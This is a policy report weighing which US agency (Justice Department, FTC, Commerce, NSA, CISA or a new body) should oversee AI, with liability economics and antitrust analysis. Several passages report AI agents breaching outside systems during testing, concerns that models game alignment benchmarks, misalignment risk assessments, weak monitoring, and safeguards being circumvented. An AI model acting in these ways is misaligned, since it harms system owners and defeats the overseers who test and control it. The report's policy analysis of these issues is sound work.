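# Which US Federal Agency Should Oversee Artificial Intelligence: The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission or a New Body

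## The candidate agencies and what each may do today

Congress has never made one federal agency responsible for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Several departments and commissions apply older laws to the parts of the technology within their jurisdiction. Since 2023, officials, scholars and AI companies have disagreed about which federal body should be the lead agency, the one with primary responsibility for overseeing AI, whether or not others share the work. Some favor the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already investigate and sue companies. Others favor the Commerce Department or the security agencies, whose staff have begun to test new models. Still others want Congress to create a new AI regulator.

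The gap in the statutes matters because a federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, explain that each agency works under an "organic statute", which sets its subject and its powers. These can include writing binding rules, deciding individual disputes, demanding documents and seeking penalties. AI spans many agencies' subjects, and some uses may fall under no agency. In their example, the Federal Communications Commission might regulate AI in telecommunications but not in health care or finance. Sharma and Rozenshtein nonetheless saw serious drawbacks in a single AI agency, and no prospect of one in the short or medium term.

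The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also advises Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely instead on existing regulators and industry-led standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for lawmakers, federal policy has relied largely on agencies' existing powers, voluntary testing and partnerships with companies.

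### The candidates

The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and represents the government in court. Its Antitrust Division enforces the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbid price-fixing, monopolizing a market by unfair means, and mergers that would substantially lessen competition. Its Criminal Division handles crimes such as fraud and computer intrusion. Neither division has an AI statute to enforce. The National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) lists national security, antitrust, civil rights and fraud laws among those the department can use against an AI company. The department may also side with AI developers against states. It has a task force that challenges state AI laws in court, and it has moved to intervene in a suit against Colorado's rules on algorithmic decisions.

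Congress created the FTC, a five-seat commission, in 1914. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices in most industries, including AI. Section 6(b) lets the commission order a company to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. The commission's powers to write rules and collect fines are narrower than Section 5's broad scope suggests. The National Law Review reports that on July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on whether AI companies deceive consumers when they steer a system away from the objectivity and accuracy that users reasonably expect.

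The Commerce Department has two relevant offices. One, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). No statute establishes it, though several bills would.

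After a September 2026 executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", the center's official name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For now, the order applies the existing statutory definition of AI to the new term, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, so the new name did not change the center's powers.

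Those powers depend on the consent of American developers. The center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with companies and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests. They also did not include every developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the center had renegotiated the older partnerships to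 reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

It is uncertain how much the public will learn from this testing. On June 26, 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent two White House officials a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The center also has little money. The think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors legislation to establish the center in statute, has said that it likely needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Sharma and Rozenshtein warned in 2024 that agencies struggle to match private-sector salaries when hiring AI specialists, which is a serious problem for a center whose whole value lies in its technical staff.

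The department's other office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has coercive power over a narrower matter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it decides which goods, software and technology need an export license, and it can fine those who export without one. It may also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which says that a particular product now needs a license. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic such a letter in June 2026, covering its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The Congressional Research Service also says that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but it does not name the legal instrument. Export law can evidently restrict a model's release, since a model offered online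 may have foreign users from its first day.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department. President Truman created it by directive in 1952 to intercept foreign communications, and it also helps protect the government's classified networks. It does not regulate American companies. The argument for involving it rests on its skill at breaking into computers and defending them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly withholds authority for mandatory licensing.

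The Department of Homeland Security is part of the debate because of its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress established in 2018 to help protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it mostly advises private companies. A 2022 statute requires it to write rules under which operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyberattacks. Sharma and Rozenshtein therefore slightly overstate CISA's limits when they class it with NIST as an agency that has no direct investigatory, rulemaking or enforcement powers and works through "soft" law. The 2022 statute gives CISA no say over the release of AI models, however.

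The last candidate, a new body, does not exist yet. It could be a freestanding commission or an office inside an existing department. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, takes the second approach and would give the rulemaking power to a new under secretary of commerce, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026).

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which dates from October 4, 2026, is a task force for coordinating policy. A presidential announcement alone could not authorize it to write binding rules or impose fines. According to Open Magazine, its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the FTC chairman, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, and the head of the federal personnel office. The Justice, Commerce and Homeland Security departments are not represented among them.

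### Harm from a use and risk from a model

Which of these bodies looks suitable depends on the type of danger. Use-level harm comes from a particular use of AI, such as fraud, discrimination or false advertising. Model-level risk comes from what an AI model can do or tends to do, whoever uses it, and can exist before the model is released.

A swindler who copies a young woman's voice from a video, phones her grandfather and begs for bail money can be charged under the federal wire fraud statute, which has covered lies told by telephone for money since 1952. The prosecutor doesn't need a theory of AI to bring the charge. This is a clear case of use-level harm, because the wrong lies in the call, and a film studio could use the same software to dub an actor. The White House framework asks Congress to "augment existing law enforcement efforts" against such scams, which means doing more under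 existing law.

A biased hiring tool is harder to classify because the flaw is in the software but the harm comes from its use. Sharma and Rozenshtein describe software that inadvertently favors some demographic groups, as systems trained on slanted data tend to do. Such software harms no applicant until an employer uses it to sort people, and the same underlying model might do no harm summarizing minutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in hiring whatever tool the employer uses, but violations can be hard to detect because applicants may never learn that software rejected them. A private plaintiff must also show a concrete injury before a court will hear the case, while an agency, as Sharma and Rozenshtein note, can investigate a systemic risk without first identifying an injured person.

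Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into well-defended networks and keeps it on its own servers. Something close to this happened in 2026, when Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous for public release and brought it to the administration's attention on April 7 (Steidler, *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*). There was no victim to compensate and no misled customer, but harm could follow if thieves copied the model, if the company later sold it widely, or if the model went beyond its instructions during a test. By the fall, AI companies had disclosed new incidents of the last kind, in which AI agents breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

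That is model-level risk, and the law used against the swindler hardly applies while the model sits unused. The same model can move into the other category in an afternoon if somebody uses it to break into a network. Unauthorized access to a computer is a federal crime, and Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who commit it with AI.

### Powers compared

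An overseer would need to learn about the unreleased model, examine it and, in the extreme case, hold it back to deal with it before that afternoon. The table shows who can do each of these things under the law as of December 2026.

| Candidate | Demand information without suspecting a violation | Write binding rules | Impose penalties | Stop a release | Test a model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
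| Justice Department, Antitrust Division | Only about large mergers, which the parties must report | No | Through a court | Through a court, if the release breaks antitrust law | No testing program |
| Justice Department, Criminal Division | No; its demands belong to criminal investigations | No | Through a court | Through a court, to halt a crime such as fraud | No testing program |
| FTC | Yes, by Section 6(b) order | Yes, on unfair or deceptive practices, by a slow procedure | Mainly for breach of a rule or earlier order, through a court | Through a court or its own proceedings, after alleging a violation | No program for dangerous capabilities |
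| Commerce Department, CAISI | No; developers volunteer it | No | No | No | Yes, in unclassified evaluations |
| Commerce Department, BIS | From exporters, through license applications and records | Yes, on exports | Yes, for export violations | In part, by requiring an export license | No testing program |
| NSA | No; developers volunteer it | Not for private developers | No | No | Yes, in classified tests of cyber capabilities |
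| Homeland Security, CISA | Narrowly, about cyberattacks and exposed systems | Narrowly, on reports of cyberattacks | No | No | Helps to design the classified tests |
| A new body | Up to Congress | Up to Congress | Up to Congress | Up to Congress | Up to Congress |

The relevant powers are split among several agencies. CAISI and the NSA can examine a model but cannot require a developer to give them access. The FTC could use a Section 6(b) order to demand documents about Mythos from Anthropic without alleging any wrongdoing, but it has no laboratory to test the model. BIS comes closest to having the power to stop a model, but export law has little bearing on one used only by Americans in the United States.

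Sharma and Rozenshtein expect agencies to make up for such gaps by sharing information and working together, and some already do. According to NIST, CAISI develops its evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, among others. NIST's list does not include the FTC or the Justice Department, the two bodies with the most experience of taking companies to court.

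### The debate since 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a federal licensing agency at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 that October, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. The AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, followed in December by a further executive order, which led to the White House recommendations of March 20, 2026, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. Anthropic took Mythos to the administration in April, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, and the FRONTIER Act went to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Lau and colleagues report, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and on September 29 company leaders signed an accord on frontier model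 safety with the president. The Super Intelligence Force followed on October 4. A revised outline of the FRONTIER Act and an outline of another House bill, the SAFE AI Act, came out in November, but Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, found no proposal that had reached a floor vote by November 27. As of December 2026, the question is left to the new Congress, in which Democrats are set to control both chambers from January.

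## Punishing harm afterwards and setting rules in advance

The Justice Department mostly acts after somebody has broken a law, while an agency that licensed AI models would act beforehand. Much of the dispute over the lead agency is therefore about when the government should act, and legal economists have studied that choice for other dangerous activities for more than forty years.

In enforcement-led oversight, an agency investigates and sues or prosecutes those who break general laws, mostly after harm or a violation has occurred. In regulator-led oversight, a body writes binding rules, inspects companies and can require corrections before harm occurs. Real agencies do some of each, and some of their tools fall between the two.

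### From prosecution to license

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that can break into company networks. A customer uses it to rob a bank, and the developer turns out to have ignored warnings from its own staff.

The harshest response is to prosecute the developer. Prosecutors would have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind, and could seek a prison sentence. In a civil suit, an agency generally needs to show only that a violation is more likely than not, and the court can order the developer to pay money or stop the conduct. The two sides may instead settle through a consent order, which binds the developer's future conduct and carries penalties for a breach. Although the order responds to a past violation, it can cover models that do not exist yet. For example, it might require the developer to test every new model for hacking ability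 for ten years.

A reporting duty applies even if no one has violated a rule. For example, every developer of a certain size might have to tell the government within three days whenever a model got out of its test environment. In an audit, an inspector also reads the developer's logs and checks whether the reports are true. Under licensing, the developer may not train or release a model until an agency agrees. Licensing also moves the burden of proof to the developer, which has to show that its model is safe enough before it can sell it. In court, the government has to show that the company did wrong, and the product usually stays on sale in the meantime.

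A consent order is a form of oversight after the fact, because the government must accuse a particular company of something to get one. A reporting duty is a rule set in advance that binds every company of a certain kind. Some agencies use both kinds of oversight. The FTC is mainly an enforcer, but its Section 6(b) order works like a one-off reporting duty.

Rules set in advance still need enforcement, since developers can ignore licensing rules if nobody penalizes them for it. Under general law the violation is usually the fraud, intrusion or injury itself, whereas a developer can violate an advance rule by skipping a test or failing to file a report, years before anyone gets hurt.

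### Shavell's four questions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared two ways of reducing accidents: making those who cause harm pay for it afterwards, and setting safety rules beforehand. Shavell had private lawsuits by victims in mind. Government lawsuits differ in some respects, but they also rely on the fear of having to pay later.

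*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) uses a simple model to show how making companies pay for the harm they cause can lead them to take the right precautions. A company spends *x* on precautions. The chance of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as spending rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, the precautions plus the expected harm. A company that must always pay for the harm it causes bears this same total, so the cheapest level of spending for the company is also the best for society. Officials don't have to work out which precautions are worthwhile, which is an advantage when they understand a technology poorly.

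In the 1984 article, Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is preferable. One is whether the company or the public authority knows more about the risk. If the company knows more, it makes sense to let it choose its precautions and hold it liable for its mistakes. Knowledge of model-level risk is split. A developer knows how it trained a model and what the model did in tests, but the NSA may know more about which networks such a model could break into, because much of that information is classified.

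Another factor is whether the company could pay for the harm. Economists call a party that cannot do so "judgment-proof". In the 2008 survey, Shavell notes that firms often cause harm well beyond their assets, and that such firms take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. A model that helped somebody to spread a dangerous pathogen could do more damage than any developer could pay for. One remedy is to let only companies with enough money or insurance take part. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements can improve behavior but may also shut out useful companies with few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can see how much care they take, and less careful otherwise. An AI insurer would therefore need to examine the developer's safeguards, much as an inspector would.

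The company might also avoid being sued. The person who uses a model to break into a network may be abroad and anonymous, and a court may blame only that person, not the developer. If the developer has published its model for anyone to download, investigators may not be able to tell which model the attacker used. An agency has an advantage over a private litigant because it doesn't need an injured plaintiff, but it still has to find out that something happened.

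The last factor is administrative cost. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more in lawyers, courts and litigants' time for every dollar that reaches a victim. Those costs arise only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. Whether inspection costs less than liability depends heavily on how many businesses there are to inspect. Checking every business that uses a chatbot would be far too expensive. But only a few companies train frontier models, and the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI needs is small compared with the harm a serious accident could do.

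Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while the law should directly constrain many activities that endanger health or the environment. Model-level risk looks more like the second group because the harm may exceed the developer's assets, the developer may avoid being sued, and there are few companies to inspect. It is less clear whether developers or regulators know more about the risks.

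Negligence law also does little to limit how much of a risky activity a company carries on, which matters for AI research. Companies pay only for harm caused by their negligence, so a careful company deciding how much of an activity to carry on ignores the accidents that happen despite its care. Courts could correct this only by ruling on the amount of activity as well as the care taken, and Shavell lists research and development among the things that are hard to build into a negligence standard. A judge might well find a developer careless for skipping a safety test, but seems much less likely to rule that it trained too many powerful models or trained them too quickly.

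### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion. If it releases a new model without a certain safeguard, there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. The safeguard costs $60 million and would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million (1% of $10 billion), so the safeguard is worth its price.

Now suppose the government has a 50% chance of winning a suit after an accident, and that if it won, the court would make the developer pay for the harm in full. The developer's expected penalty is 1% × 50% × $10 billion, or $50 million. That is less than the cost of the safeguard, so a developer that cares only about money leaves the safeguard out.

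Shavell gives the standard remedy. If a company pays only with probability *q*, the court should set the sanction at the harm divided by *q*. Here that doubles the sanction to $20 billion and raises the expected penalty to $100 million, so the developer buys the safeguard. However, a $20 billion sanction takes all the developer's assets. The table includes two harder cases. In one, the accident is difficult to trace and the chance of a successful suit drops to 10%. In the other, the accident does $100 billion of harm and the safeguard costs $400 million.

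| Case | Sanction needed | Most the developer can pay | Expected harm | Expected penalty | Cost of safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction equals the harm | $20 billion, but the court orders $10 billion | $20 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $60 million | No |
| Sanction doubled | $20 billion | $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $60 million | Yes |
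| Accident hard to trace | $100 billion | $20 billion | $100 million | $20 million | $60 million | No |
| Much larger accident | $200 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $400 million | No |

The expected harm from the large accident is ten times as great as before, but the expected penalty is the same because the developer cannot lose more than it has. However high Congress sets the fine, this developer will not spend more than $100 million to avoid it. In general, a fine can make a company take full account of a harm only if the company's assets are at least *h/q*, the harm divided by the chance of a successful suit.

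The cap matters less for Google and Microsoft than for a start-up because they have far more than $20 billion, so it would bind only in a larger catastrophe. A company's shares would also probably collapse after such an accident, just when it had to pay. The threat of prison doesn't depend on assets, but it requires a crime. Statutes often set civil penalties per violation or per day, with little connection to the harm done.

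The example also assumes that the developer knows the risk is 1%. If its staff believe the risk is 0.1%, they will calculate the expected penalty in the table's second row as $10 million instead of $100 million, and leave the safeguard out even though the court has set the sanction correctly. A fine gives a developer a reason to study the risk, but doesn't guarantee that its estimate will be right.

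### Who knows how dangerous a model is

Developers know more about their models than the public does, and Anthropic's dealings with an outside reviewer show how large the gap can be. On August 14, 2026, the company published a redacted report on the risks of its models. One section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

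Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an official who had read only the published report would have come away too confident.

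The same report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and stated that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to 2.

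A third disclosure in the report concerned a failure in Anthropic's filters, which should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on chats with the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The public learned of this in August. Whatever the legal merits, an enforcement agency that waited for a complaint would have had nothing to act on during those eleven months.

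So far this favors an overseer with the power to demand internal evidence, but the METR reviews also show how much the developer itself does not know. METR had far more access for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but reported that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to put it together. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since the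 previous report.

A government inspector would therefore start with fewer facts than the developer and might end up just as uncertain. The inspector could still give an independent judgment and compare several developers, which no single company can do. Outside criticism has already had some effect. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review, anticipating changes to the public text.

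This evidence comes from one company, and a fairly open one. The October misalignment review was also light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut passages from it but did neither, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change during the publication process. For the later study of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a weaker one for keeping it from a government inspector with a duty of confidentiality. Developers can also choose not to invite METR at all.

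### The case for waiting

The best argument against early rules is that nobody yet knows what they should require. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game them. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. If Congress made a high benchmark score a condition of release, developers would have a strong incentive to train for the score.

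Lawmakers could also regulate the wrong event. Many proposals would apply when a company releases a model. But Anthropic's August report includes an internal model, identified only as Model 2, that the company has no plans to release, and the AI agents that breached outside systems in 2026 did so during testing. A release license would not have covered either case. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) judged periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than a review of each model at release. If Congress had required release licenses by law in 2023, it might now be struggling to amend that law.

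Enforcement has the advantage of starting from an actual event. Shavell (2012) shows in a simple model that a negligence rule costs less to enforce than regulation, because the authorities examine conduct only after harm has occurred. They can therefore examine it more closely. A court can spend months on a developer's emails and test logs after one accident, while an inspector with dozens of models to review will tend to rely on a checklist. Sharma and Rozenshtein argue that agencies that decide individual cases can address problems nobody foresaw when the rules were written, and that these decisions guide other companies over time. They also warn that burdensome rules could slow useful work in fields such as health care and keep new companies out of the market.

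Finally, general law already covers many uses of AI, from voice-cloning scams to biased hiring tools. If most of the harm from AI is of this kind, the government might do better to hire more prosecutors than to create a licensing office.

This last argument is right about harm from the misuse of AI. An AI regulator that focused on telephone scams would mostly duplicate prosecutors' work. But the argument doesn't apply to a dangerous model that nobody has misused yet.

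The argument from ignorance is strong against licensing and detailed technical standards, but much weaker against reporting duties and audits of the facts. An agency does not need to know the right safety test to ask what a model did last month or whether a filter was switched on. Cotra's own remedy is more openness about the evidence, because safety standards can't develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. As Sharma and Rozenshtein note, an agency can also change its rules more freely than a court can depart from precedent, though it usually has to publish a proposal and respond to comments first.

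Learning from real cases means that somebody has to suffer the first harm. That is a sad but tolerable way to make law about telephone scams, but plainly not about engineered pathogens. Reporting duties would allow learning with less harm, because they would cover near misses too. When a model gets out of its test environment and does no damage, there is often nobody to sue and so no case for a court to learn from, but engineers who read the report may learn a good deal.

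Concern about innovation can even be a reason to set rules in advance. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that because courts make mistakes, a company that can't predict whether it will lose a lawsuit may stay out of a useful business. The government can encourage that business by setting a safety standard in advance and reducing or removing the liability of companies that meet it. This is worthwhile when society gains more from the activity than the companies do, which many people believe is true of AI. It also requires a standard that makes products safer. If the tests are as easy to game as Cotra fears, a company could pass them, gain protection from lawsuits and release a dangerous model anyway, and the public would lose the deterrent of a later suit without being any safer.

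## The case for the Justice Department and the reach of antitrust law

In *Justice Department Is the Best Bet for Primary Oversight of AI* (Bloomberg Law, April 2024), Ediberto Román, a law professor at Florida International University, argues that the Justice Department should be the main agency overseeing AI. The opinion piece compares the department only with the FTC and gives four reasons for preferring the department. Its lawyers had learned about AI by investigating Google's search engine. It can bring criminal as well as civil cases. It has jurisdiction over nonprofits, and OpenAI was organized as one. Finally, it belongs to the executive branch, so it would follow the president's AI policy, whereas the FTC was an independent agency and might not.

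Nearly all the harm Román describes is harm to competition, though he writes about "primary oversight" and "regulating" AI. Google spent more than $26 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers, and he fears that it will do the same for its Gemini chatbot. He worries that the FTC would take too long to learn the industry and stop anticompetitive tactics. He mentions public safety once, near the end. The article is therefore mainly an argument about which antitrust enforcer should take the AI cases. To show that the department should be the lead agency for AI in general, Román would also have to show that the laws it enforces cover dangers unrelated to competition.

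### Clearance and the 2024 split

The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce federal antitrust law. To avoid investigating the same company twice, they consult before either opens an investigation and decide which one will take the matter, a process called clearance. The law firm Steptoe explains that the choice often depends on past experience. The FTC takes many health care and pharmaceutical matters, and the department takes defense and agriculture. Only the department handles criminal cases. The choice is harder in new industries. A dispute over a merger can use up days or weeks of the 30 days allowed by law for a first review, and a dispute over a company's conduct can last for months.

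The two agencies had already divided the largest technology companies, with Google and Apple going to the department and Meta and Amazon to the FTC. When Román wrote, they could not agree about AI, but they reached a deal two months later, in early June 2024. According to Mintz's *FTC and DOJ Divide Responsibility over AI Antitrust Oversight*, the FTC took the major software companies, and the department took a large chip manufacturer. The software companies were Microsoft and OpenAI, and the chip manufacturer was Nvidia, whose processors most frontier developers use. The FTC therefore received the company that Román had thought it was badly placed to oversee.

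Jonathan Kanter, who then led the Antitrust Division, said the department was examining "monopoly choke points" in AI. Mintz reports that enforcers were also interested in "acqui-hires", in which a large company obtains a smaller company's expertise without buying the company, and so usually avoids having to report a merger. However, *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) argues that partnerships between technology platforms and AI developers are most likely an efficient division of labor, in which the platforms supply money and computing power and the developers build models.

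Neither the Justice Department nor the Federal Trade Commission appears to have brought an antitrust case against Nvidia, Microsoft or OpenAI by early December 2026. Antitrust investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether an inquiry is moving slowly or has been dropped.

Congress could end the need for clearance. The One Agency Act, which Senator Mike Lee first introduced in 2020, would move the FTC's antitrust cases and staff to the department. The House Judiciary Committee added it to a budget bill in spring 2025 but removed it within days, partly because of doubts that it qualified under the Senate's budget rules, Steptoe reports. The act would give the department every federal antitrust case about AI. It would also abolish the FTC's authority over unfair methods of competition, which some lawyers consider broader than the statutes the department enforces.

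### What the antitrust statutes prohibit

The department's antitrust powers over AI companies come mostly from three provisions.

| Provision | What it bans | What the government must show | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Agreements that unreasonably restrain trade | An agreement and, for most kinds, harm to competition | A court order ending the agreement; fines and prison in criminal cases |
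| Sherman Act, section 2 | Monopolizing a market, or attempting or conspiring to do so | For monopolization, monopoly power and conduct that unfairly shuts out rivals | A court order changing the company's conduct or, rarely, breaking it up |
| Clayton Act, section 7 | Acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition | A likely effect on competition | A court order blocking the deal or requiring the sale of a business |

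Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Merely having a monopoly is legal. A company breaks section 2 only if it wins or keeps the monopoly by shutting out rivals rather than by selling a better product.

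A person who fixes prices can go to prison for up to ten years. In a civil case under these provisions, the Justice Department can ask a judge to stop the conduct, rewrite contracts or split up the company, but it can't ask for a fine. Private parties who have suffered losses can sue for three times the amount, so a company may face a greater risk from its customers than from the government.

Román is right about criminal powers, since the FTC cannot prosecute anyone. But prosecutors can bring charges only for a crime, and a company that builds a dangerous model may not have committed one.

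### The Google cases

The department sued Google over search in October 2020, two years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Román expected working on the case to prepare the department's lawyers for AI, because search engines and AI models both rely on data, predictive algorithms and cloud computing.

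Román was partly right, and the department won a remedy for the danger he described. In his remedies opinion of September 2, 2025, Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. It had played little part in the 2023 trial but was central to the remedies hearing. Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, search engine, Chrome browser or voice assistant, so that it could not repeat in AI what it had done in search. He also ordered Google to share some of its search index and data about users' searches with qualifying competitors, potentially including AI developers. In December 2025 he limited Google's default contracts for search and AI apps to one year.

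But generative AI also gave Mehta a reason for restraint. He let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because well-funded AI companies had started to compete with it, and he refused to make Google sell Chrome. In March 2025, the department had already dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, and asked only for advance notice of new investments. Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, concluded that the country needed a more forward-looking competition policy for AI.

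Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court in Washington to uphold the monopoly finding but to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports. In the trial court, they still disagree over how to carry out the remedies, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

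The department's other monopoly case against Google, over the tools that place advertisements on websites, has followed a similar course. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to break up that business and instead ordered changes in Google's conduct, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. Vaheesan (2026) complained in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that two judges had found that Google broke the law but left it with its competitive weapons. Vaheesan is not neutral, since he works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

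A remedy that arrives after five years can still help competitors, particularly in a market as durable as search, but it would be of little use against a model that becomes dangerous within weeks of its release. The search case taught the department's lawyers a great deal about default contracts, market shares and search data, which would help them in a lawsuit over the distribution of Gemini. But they did not need to know how to test a model to win the case, and had no reason to find out whether Gemini could help somebody attack a power grid.

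### OpenAI and the nonprofit argument

Román's point about nonprofits is legally sound, because the Sherman Act applies to them while the FTC's power over them is limited. But the argument was already weak for OpenAI in 2024, because OpenAI had sold its products through a for-profit subsidiary since 2019 and the FTC had opened an investigation of the company in 2023.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint the directors. The company that builds and sells the models is plainly a business, so the FTC has little difficulty claiming jurisdiction over it.

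The restructuring also showed that state attorneys general supervise nonprofit AI developers. Those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the plan under state laws that protect charitable assets. Before letting it go ahead, they obtained safety commitments, including one that directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' profits when deciding safety and security questions. These commitments address the risks of AI models more directly than anything in the Google cases, and federal antitrust enforcers had no part in obtaining them.

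### A department that follows the president

Román assumed that the Justice Department's closeness to the White House would help it oversee AI. At the time, President Biden was directing agencies across the government to manage AI's risks. President Trump has used that closeness to protect AI developers from state regulators.

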